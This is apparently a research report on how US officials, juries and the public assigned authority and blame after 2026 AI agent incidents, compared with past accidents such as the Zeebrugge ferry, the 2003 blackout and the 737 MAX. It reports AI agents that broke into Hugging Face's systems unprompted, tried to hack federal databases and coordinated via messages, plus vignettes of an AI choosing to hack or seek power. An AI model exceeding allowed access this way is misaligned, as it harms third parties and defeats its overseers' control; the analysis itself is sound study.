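On September 29 Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. In response, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office in November. The Pentagon said the office's programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption, and the new term does not change existing AI regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

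The office's redesigned website now names only two leaders, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and battlefield awareness. If such a system caused an accident, outsiders would find it harder to identify the officials responsible.

Trump wants to improve AI's poor public image, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), so the renaming does not look like an attempt to frighten anyone. He has said that the SEC will make the term mandatory too. Securitization requires an audience to see a grave threat, whereas this campaign is meant to make people admire the technology.

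The steps of 2026 changed officials' powers by very different amounts.

| Step | Date | What officials gained |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on military AI | June 5 | An instruction to keep developers from disabling or changing AI that the military depends on |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | June 12 to 30 | Temporary control over foreign access, under existing powers |
| White House accord | September 29 | Voluntary promises, with some deadlines added in December |
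| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | A forum for coordination and a planned channel for incident reports, but no clear power to enforce them |
| Justice Department task force | October 13, announced November 5 | Advance notice, on request, of federal investigations and charges |
| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | November | A new name |

The steps taken before the July attack gave the government more control over AI companies than the steps taken after it. This fits the forecasts based on rivalry and military use better than the idea that security agencies take control when nobody is to blame.

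Trump has also repeatedly refused to order a slowdown, the most obvious use of exceptional power. Kupor told Axios that the Force had to work on the basis that innovation must not face a bottleneck. He thought rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete, and suggested that different federal agencies might end up regulating AI in their own fields. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders have asked for it.

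Security officials don't necessarily want more control over developers. Curi reports that Michael, the Pentagon's representative, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, worry that new rules would slow American companies down. Bessent and Wiles, neither of whom runs a security agency, have quietly encouraged more oversight. The Commerce Department manages the existing voluntary reviews of new models. A defence department that wants the best models quickly may prefer a lightly regulated supplier to one it has to supervise.

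### Whether the July attack caused these steps

The June measures cannot have been a response to the July attack. The executive order of June 2 was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). That was four days before an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages. Gold Eagle followed from the June order, so the July 15 announcement was probably not a response to the attack, which Hugging Face had not yet disclosed.

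The evidence about the later steps is mixed. CNN reported that the Force was created "in the wake of" incidents in which agents went rogue and tried to hack federal databases, but this doesn't establish that the incidents caused its creation. In his announcement, Trump cited the accord as the occasion. He had first promised an AI task force in September, when pressure for guardrails was growing because the midterm elections were approaching and voters were angry about data centres and electricity prices and afraid of losing their jobs.

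The accord's December follow-up is a better clue, because in it the companies promised to monitor their models so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This promise would probably not have been central to an AI safety agreement if agents had not spent the year getting into other people's systems. But the wording could reflect the attacks on government websites or Anthropic's disclosures as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

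Only one step has a documented link to a particular incident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that Anthropic's visa applications spurred the Force's first action. The applications did far less damage than the July attack, but they reached a government department, and the company responsible had already come forward. Officials therefore seem to have reacted more to the target and the slow reporting than to the absence of a culprit.

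The incidents of 2026 together probably helped produce the accord and the Force, and made controlling agents a concern of both. There is no good evidence that the July attack alone caused either. The attack may have had even less influence on the Justice Department's memorandum, since the memorandum's stated concerns are misuse and protecting American leadership in AI.

### Compulsory reporting in China

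China already gives officials some of the authority that the Force was only asking companies to accept. Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the system, is a civilian regulator closely tied to the Communist Party. The police also receive reports about critical infrastructure and suspected crimes.

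Chinese law has long treated cybersecurity as part of national security. The normal rules already give officials extensive powers, so they do not need a frightening incident to persuade an audience that those rules should be set aside. They can also demand information even if no one has identified an attacker. In the United States, the Force had to rely on a warning because Congress had not created a general duty to report such incidents.

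The Chinese rules also have a weakness that American legislators could avoid. They place the duty to report mainly on the operator whose network suffers the incident. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would probably have had to report the July attack within hours if the damage was serious enough. A developer in OpenAI's position might have had to report only the damage to its own systems, even though it had the evidence of whose agents were responsible.

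## Whom people blame when a machine does harm

Each forecast about who gains authority after an AI incident depends on a guess about how the public will react. If people care less about a harm because a machine did it, a developer has less to fear from juries, customers and legislators. If they blame the company, courts and regulators will have public support for acting against it. If they fear the machine itself, they may accept the exceptional powers that securitization requires.

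Psychologists have tested parts of these guesses with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change one detail at a time, such as whether a person or a machine made a fatal mistake. Pollsters have asked about real AI companies, but mostly about who should control the technology.

### Automated cars and hiring software

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can step in. Either driver may be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does not intervene, so both make a mistake. Participants rated how much the human was to blame, and how much the car or the company that designed it was to blame.

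When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants, but under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000. People seem to blame the machine less in such cases, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

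People blamed the car and its maker less when a human was in the car. Combined blame ratings for the two averaged about 76 when the car drove alone, 60 when a human was monitoring it and 49 when it was monitoring a human. OpenAI's agents resemble the car that drives alone, because nobody approved their steps. If an employee had approved them, even as a formality, people might have blamed OpenAI less.

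Discrimination is a different case, because people seem less outraged when software does it than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) described a company that hired almost no women because its screening process gave them lower scores. Half the participants read that a human specialist did the screening, and the other half that an algorithm did. Among 770 Americans, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). It was 0.26 in a British sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the population.

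Participants were less outraged because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. This explanation fits discrimination, where motive is much of the wrong, better than it fits a break-in. It also concerns anger at the act, and people were less lenient toward the company. In a study of 458 people, participants were angrier at a company that used an algorithm for screening than at one that used a person, even before they learned about any discrimination. After they learned about it, their anger at the two companies was about the same (65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance). Another group compared two such companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60).

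The company benefited most from using an algorithm when Bigman and colleagues asked about legal liability. They told 225 men in the United States and Canada that rejected applicants were suing for intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 when a human had screened the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had, an effect size of 0.61. Participants had read that the claim required proof of intent, and it is reasonable to doubt that a company intended what its software did. The result could therefore help a developer who blames the model, but probably more in lawsuits under hacking statutes, which also require intent or knowledge, than in negligence cases.

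Teaching people about AI might not remove the difference. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who considered themselves average or better informed about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by the human. The least informed were equally outraged by both.

### Robots and the people behind them

Some people will blame a machine directly. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Participants thought the pollution was about equally wrong in all three cases. Their judgments depended on whether Jarvis knew about the side effect.

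Later papers describe their results on blame differently. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, write that participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, whereas Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe similar blame for a human, a group and a robot. Either way, participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show whether blaming a robot reduces the blame people place on its owner.

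*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) treated people's willingness to blame a system separately from their judgments of its designers and users. In another experiment by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues summarise, respondents held developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. People can thus blame a machine and still expect its developer to pay for the harm.

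There is also evidence that judgments of a machine do not carry over to the people behind it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe a study that used stories based on publicised AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly but did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users. This result may differ from other findings partly because of the questions participants were asked, since asking who should pay reminds people that a machine has no money.

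### When the AI chooses to do harm

Carro and Lagnado ran the experiments closest to the events of 2026. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and the three versions differ in how much the AI decides for itself. About 160 British and American participants each read one version and rated the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

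| What the AI decides | Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The means | The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | The AI decides to seek power and hacks to get money for it | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself, but blame rose no further when it also chose its own goal. Most people would call an AI that seeks power "rogue", yet participants judged it much like one that committed a crime to carry out a harmless request. If this holds more generally, the public cares a great deal about whether anyone ordered the harm and much less about whether the agent had its own aims. The July attack belongs in the middle row, because OpenAI set the task and the agents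 chose to break into Hugging Face.

Bigman and colleagues found something similar when they described their hiring algorithm to some participants as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions. These participants thought the algorithm was more prejudiced than did those who read that it was a tool, but they were no more outraged. Describing machines as having minds may therefore affect what people believe about an incident more than how angry they are.

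Participants blamed a person more than an AI for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, blame averaged 94 for the person and 25 for the AI.

Another of their experiments added the developer. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. In both versions, participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm, and they judged it about the same. Adding the developer reduced blame for the user but hardly changed judgments of the AI.

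This is good evidence against the fear that people who blame an AI will forget about the company that made it. It also suggests that a developer gains little public sympathy by not knowing about a danger it should have looked for, which is closer to Sher's view of blame than to Zimmerman's. OpenAI's statement that its response leaders did not know about the message board may therefore help it more in court than with the public. However, the developer behaved badly in both versions, so Carro and Lagnado did not test how people judge a careful developer whose system does something nobody could have foreseen, the case where philosophers are most likely to find a responsibility gap.

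They also divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, this division reduced blame for the user from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. People seem to assign each participant less responsibility when a story has more of them. An account of hundreds of agents instructing one another might similarly reduce blame for a developer, but this is a guess because the experiment did not include one.

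In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, participants put more blame on companies. In one scenario, the model pretended to have authority, and 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. Some also thought that warnings such as "this is an AI system" were the company's attempt to deflect blame. Participants may have blamed the company more because manipulation seems like something a business would design, while few people would suspect a company of designing its AI to rob banks.

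### What jurors do with the machine's share

A court cannot order a machine to pay, so jurors who blame it have to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (not the Princeton team that wrote about corporate accountability) tested how people assign it. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. After learning the basic legal tests for fault, they divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

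Thirty-six per cent of the participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide it again. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, at least some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company.

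The range is wide because a larger share does not always mean more blame. Suppose a juror gives 40 per cent to the company and 20 per cent each to the user, the victim and the AI. If the juror removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 25 per cent, even though the juror thinks no worse of the victim. Every participant also went through the two stages in the same order, so some may simply have changed their minds. The experiment shows that the machine's share does not automatically go to the company, but it gives only a rough idea of how much the company saves.

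Even a small shift of blame onto the victim can matter. If the loss is $100,000 and the victim is 1 per cent at fault, the victim recovers $99,000 under a rule that reduces the award in proportion, but nothing under the strictest American rule. California uses the proportional rule. If Hugging Face sued and some jurors privately blamed the agents, the flaws in Hugging Face's own software would be the obvious place to put that blame, since there was no separate user to take a share.

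Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest making each careless party that deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole award. If jurors blamed a user who had no money, the victim could collect from the company instead. The rule would not help with any fault that jurors shifted to the victim.

Hugging Face might also do better in court than an ordinary victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite the psychologist Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals and were suspicious of injured individuals. In a lawsuit between two technology companies, neither attitude clearly favours the defendant.

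The mock jurors blamed the AI much less often than one would expect from Carro and Lagnado's figures. One reason is probably that the mock jurors had learned to think about legal fault, while Carro and Lagnado simply asked about blame. The mock jurors also read different stories, none of which involved an AI that decided to commit a crime. Their answers are a better guide to a verdict, but their 36 per cent is probably too low for a case in which agents broke into another company on their own initiative.

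### Short stories and real disasters

Researchers who use vignettes tell participants exactly what happened. After the July attack, the public did not know for five days whose agents were responsible, and it learned about the earlier warnings only in late August. By then many people had presumably formed an opinion. Companies and prosecutors also give competing accounts of a real incident, which may affect blame more than any detail an experimenter can change.

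Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that they measured what people said rather than what they did, and that people outside Britain and the United States may think differently. They also note that judgments might change if a story made clear that someone was testing the AI's abilities. That was the situation in July. Some people might excuse a company for trying to learn how dangerous its models were, while others might blame it more for testing them without adequate safeguards.

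Another problem is that a story may not convey how severe a harm is. In Stuart and Kneer's story, participants thought the pollution only slightly more wrong when many people fell seriously ill than when nobody did. Real deaths, with photographs and grieving families, would surely have a stronger effect. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the car research, claimed that its findings matched public reaction to a fatal Tesla crash, citing the press's focus on an unfounded rumour about the driver. One crash is weak support, and press coverage is not the same as public opinion.

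### Polls since the July attack

Polls record the views of people who have followed real events, but those events include more than the July attack. By September 2026, researchers had also publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, and several company leaders had called for a slowdown. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on September 20, found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That increase is small enough to be chance, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI's August reports affected opinion.

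The public also worries about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, in which most respondents had this worry. They wanted companies and the government to manage the technology together. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told reporters about the killer robots in *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job.

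These fears do not amount to support for a security takeover. Slightly under half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China highly important. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23 per cent chose staying ahead. The rivalry that drives most forecasts of state control therefore seems to matter more to officials than to voters.

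Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Both answers fit the forecast that technical regulators will gain authority. But "federal officials" could mean the Federal Trade Commission, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the Pentagon, and few voters would be likely to distinguish between them. People do not necessarily trust those now in charge, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought that either party would do better.

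No pollster seems to have asked during these months who should pay when an agent harms a stranger. Someone could blame OpenAI for the July attack and still want its engineers to fix the problem, because they understand the models best. Another person could blame nobody but want strict rules, because punishing people would not prevent the next attack.

Awad and colleagues made a similar argument about cars. They expected juries to blame machines too little when a human had also made a mistake, and concluded that national regulators might have to set the safety standards instead. If they are right, weak public blame is a reason to give regulators more authority, though legislators might not grant it without public anger.

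## Who gained authority after earlier accidents without a clear culprit

It is too early to know whether public anger about AI incidents will give anyone lasting powers. Older accidents are more informative because prosecutors, judges and legislators have had years to respond to them. This section compares five: the capsizing of a British ferry in 1987, a blackout across North America in 2003, the American stock market's "flash crash" in 2010, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

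People made mistakes in all five accidents. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility leading theories let us assign and the larger amount people strongly feel somebody should bear. An accident can therefore lack a clear culprit even if a dozen people did something wrong, because none of them did anything bad enough to account for the result.

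### The ferry

The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Mr Justice Sheen led the official investigation and delivered his report on July 24, and the transport secretary announced it to Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1987).

The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* reports that Sheen singled out the captain, the first officer and the assistant boatswain for blame, and also accused the ferry's owners of "staggering complacency". Captains had asked the company for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had treated the idea as a joke.

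In 1990 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had acted on Sheen's recommendations through the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). The Act made it an offence for an owner not to take reasonable steps to operate a ship safely. In 1989 the government also set up the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates accidents at sea without assigning blame. MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) describes the branch's creation as one outcome of the ferry investigation.

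The criminal courts took much longer. In July 1988 an MP asked what the government was doing to hold those responsible to account, and the minister began his reply by listing safety recommendations and describing ship inspections (Hansard, 1988). Prosecutors charged the operating company and seven people with manslaughter in 1989. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but only if a senior person who represented its "directing mind" was guilty. Prosecutors could not combine the smaller failings of several people to prove the company's guilt, and the case against it collapsed in 1990.

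Parliament changed this with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, a company is guilty if the way its senior managers organised its work played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty of care, and the breach caused a death. No individual has to be guilty. The ferry disaster was one reason for the change, and another was the failure of a similar prosecution after a rail crash at Southall in 1997. Parliament took 20 years to close the legal gap that the ferry disaster had exposed, while the new investigator started work within two years.

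The old and new rules correspond to the two views of corporate blame that divide philosophers. If OpenAI's agents had killed someone, the old rule would probably have protected the company from a manslaughter charge because its knowledge about the message board was scattered. Under the 2007 Act, a prosecutor could treat this as evidence of bad organisation.

### The blackout and normal accidents

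On August 14, 2003, a blackout left up to 50 million people without electricity in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Officials in each country first blamed the other. Canadian ministers attributed the blackout to lightning at a power plant in New York and then to a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, neither of which had happened. Others suspected terrorists. The two governments formed a joint task force with working groups on the electric system, nuclear plants and security. The security group found no sign of an attack.

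The real causes were a series of small failures at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and at the organisation that coordinated the region's grid:

1. Shortly after 2 p.m., software that should have warned FirstEnergy's operators of trouble stopped working, and for more than an hour they did not notice.
2. The regional coordinator had a computer model that could have revealed the danger, but an analyst had left its automatic updates switched off after a repair.
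3. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. Each failure forced more current through the remaining lines.
4. Just before 4:06 p.m., another important line shut down. Over the next seven minutes, automatic equipment disconnected lines and generators from Ohio to New York to protect them from damage, faster than anyone could intervene.

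In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that large systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to avoid them. A system is complex if small failures can combine in ways that its operators neither expect nor understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with no slack in which to stop the process. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

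Perrow's theory fits the last seven minutes of the blackout very well. The earlier hours look more like ordinary neglect, since trimming trees is neither complex nor fast. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) listed inadequate tree trimming among the main causes, found seven violations of the industry's reliability standards, and concluded that the blackout had been preventable. Perrow could accept this, because a system may be bound to fail sometimes even if careful people could have prevented each failure. The task force's review of earlier large outages supports him, since it found their causes "strikingly similar".

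If accidents are normal in Perrow's sense, punishing the operators on duty will not prevent the next one, and it makes more sense to change the rules for the whole system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force took this approach in *August 14th Blackout* (2004), in which its leaders told the president and the prime minister that compliance with reliability rules must become mandatory, with substantial penalties. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the power industry had founded after an earlier blackout in 1965, wrote the rules but could not fine anyone for breaking them. ACHR News (2004) reported that the task force also wanted NERC to have funding that would make it independent of the companies it oversaw.

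Congress passed the necessary law in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved NERC as the enforcer in 2006, and the first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. Regulators used the new power after a 2008 outage in Florida, and the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million. Nobody paid a regulatory fine for the 2003 blackout itself, because the standards that companies had violated were voluntary.

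Congress had already considered proposals for compulsory rules for several years before the blackout, following large outages in the western states in 1996. According to Electric Energy Online, the blackout added urgency to that debate. The task force also helped after its report came out, because the two governments extended its mandate to see that companies and officials carried out its recommendations. In September 2006 it published a final assessment of each one.

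### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. An early rumour blamed a trader for supposedly typing "billion" instead of "million". Twelve days later, the staffs of the two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published preliminary findings. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, they drew attention to one of some 250 firms that traded a popular futures contract that afternoon, because it had only sold.

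According to the final report, published on September 30, an investment firm had used a computer program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth more than $4 billion, in a nervous market with few buyers. The program adjusted its sales to the volume of trading but ignored the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". The firm that started the selling had not broken any rule by doing so.

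In June 2010, five weeks after the crash and before this explanation appeared, the SEC approved rules that automatically paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2012 it approved price limits to replace these pauses, initially as a pilot, which began in April 2013 and became permanent in 2019. Also in 2012, it ordered the exchanges to build a record of every order in the market, but they did not begin collecting this data until 2020.

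In April 2015, after most of the new rules were in place, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing huge sell orders that he intended to cancel. Such orders, a form of spoofing, trick other traders into thinking that prices are about to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash, since he had used similar methods on many days when the market did not collapse.

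His case shows that "no clear culprit" can describe what investigators know at the time, and that institutions may change before anyone learns more. Anyone who studied the 2010 crash in 2012 would have counted it as an accident with no individual offender. Regulators had missed Sarao's part partly because they had no complete record of who placed and cancelled which orders.

### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

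An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the car's automated system failed, was in the driver's seat. The next day Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that Uber was probably not at fault.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault, concluded in November 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the driver instead. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency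 braking.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of tests. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

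Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation. Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she warned that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would have seen. The following year, Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

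Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In court, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road, and her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time after Uber put her in the car without a second employee (Newsday, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and never faced charges.

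In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in Vasquez's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even with little control over what the system did. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where operators in 1979 switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct gauge for an important water level and relied on a misleading reading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

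The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the NTSB also called long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber chose to rely on one person for a monotonous job that people are known to do badly. Vasquez was at fault, but her conviction left her with a share of the blame that looks too large beside Uber's.

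Technical regulators gained little authority. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. In its March 2020 reply, NHTSA kept these assessments voluntary. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but it used existing powers and was responding partly to Tesla crashes. The order proved useful after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, and in 2024 it paid penalties to NHTSA and the Justice Department.

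### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines jet of the same type crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor and had not explained it in the pilots' manuals.

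After the first crash, Boeing pointed to the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated internally that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months later. OpenAI's restart of July 7 closely resembles this case, except that in Boeing's case a regulator shared the decision.

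By 2021 it was clear that Boeing was at fault. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to avoid prosecution for fraud. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement and revived the criminal case, but a judge dismissed it in November 2025 at the department's request.

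The FAA had allowed Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and created penalties for managers who improperly pressured them. Congress gave more authority to an agency that it thought had failed. The FAA also lost influence abroad. European regulators had usually relied on its judgement of American aircraft, but they checked the 737 MAX for themselves and cleared it two months after the FAA did.

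### Whether a missing culprit helps technical regulators

| Accident | First explanation | Liability of individuals | Liability of the company | Who gained lasting powers, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, 1987 | Mistakes by the crew and sloppiness by the owners | No convictions | Manslaughter case collapsed in 1990 | MAIB after 2 years; prosecutors of companies after 20 |
| Blackout, 2003 | Lightning or a fire in the other country | None | No regulatory fine | FERC and NERC after almost 4 years |
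| Flash crash, 2010 | A typing error | One trader, charged after 5 years | None for starting the selling | The SEC after 5 weeks, though its price limits became permanent only after almost 9 years |
| Tempe, 2018 | The pedestrian | Safety driver, convicted after 5 years | Settlement, no charges | NHTSA after 3 years, but only to receive crash reports |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Maintenance and pilots | One employee, acquitted | Boeing paid and admitted deception | The FAA 26 months after the first crash |

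Technical bodies gained something in every case, as the forecast predicts, but they did so whether or not anyone found a culprit. The FAA gained new powers just before Boeing admitted deceiving it, when a congressional inquiry had already blamed the company at length. This counts against the idea that authority moves to regulators because no culprit can be found.

Tempe seems to support a weaker version of the idea, because regulators gained least in the one case where a court convicted the person nearest to the machine. Perhaps having someone easy to blame reduces the pressure for reform. But prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020, after NHTSA had decided to leave safety assessments voluntary. It is at least as likely that regulators gained little because the crash killed one person rather than hundreds, or because Arizona wanted to attract companies developing automated cars.

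A better explanation for the differences is that legislators and regulators act fastest when someone has already prepared a reform. NERC's standards existed before the 2003 blackout and only needed legal force. American exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since the crash of 1987, so the SEC could quickly apply the same method to single companies. In 2018, nobody had an equally developed scheme for regulating tests of automated cars on public roads.

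Large blackouts with similar causes in 1965, 1977 and 1996 did not produce compulsory federal standards, so the lack of a clear culprit is not enough to empower a regulator. Disasters that led to no reform are easy to overlook, because people remember accidents that changed something and governments commission long reports on accidents they intend to act on. Five famous cases therefore make the link between accidents and reform look stronger than it is. In *From Crisis to Reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) warn against optimism because research has found many crises that led to no reform. In the studies of European policy that Baumgartner (2025) introduces, crises likewise brought change only selectively and under certain conditions.

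### How officials exploit a crisis

Political scientists who study disasters focus more on the arguments that follow than on what went wrong. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe these arguments as framing contests, in which officials and their critics compete to explain how serious an event was, what caused it and who was responsible. Each side tries to escape blame, gain political strength and promote the policies it already favoured. Officials usually prefer to describe an accident as bad luck or somebody else's doing, while their critics present it as a symptom of deeper failures.

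All five accidents produced contests of this kind. When the final report on the flash crash appeared, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement published in ThinkAdvisor (2010) that it reaffirmed the importance of steps her agency had already taken. Boeing described the first crash as a problem of maintenance and piloting, which required only a software update from its own engineers. Even "human error" and "no one culprit" are frames, because the first leads reformers to training and dismissals and the second to new rules for everyone.

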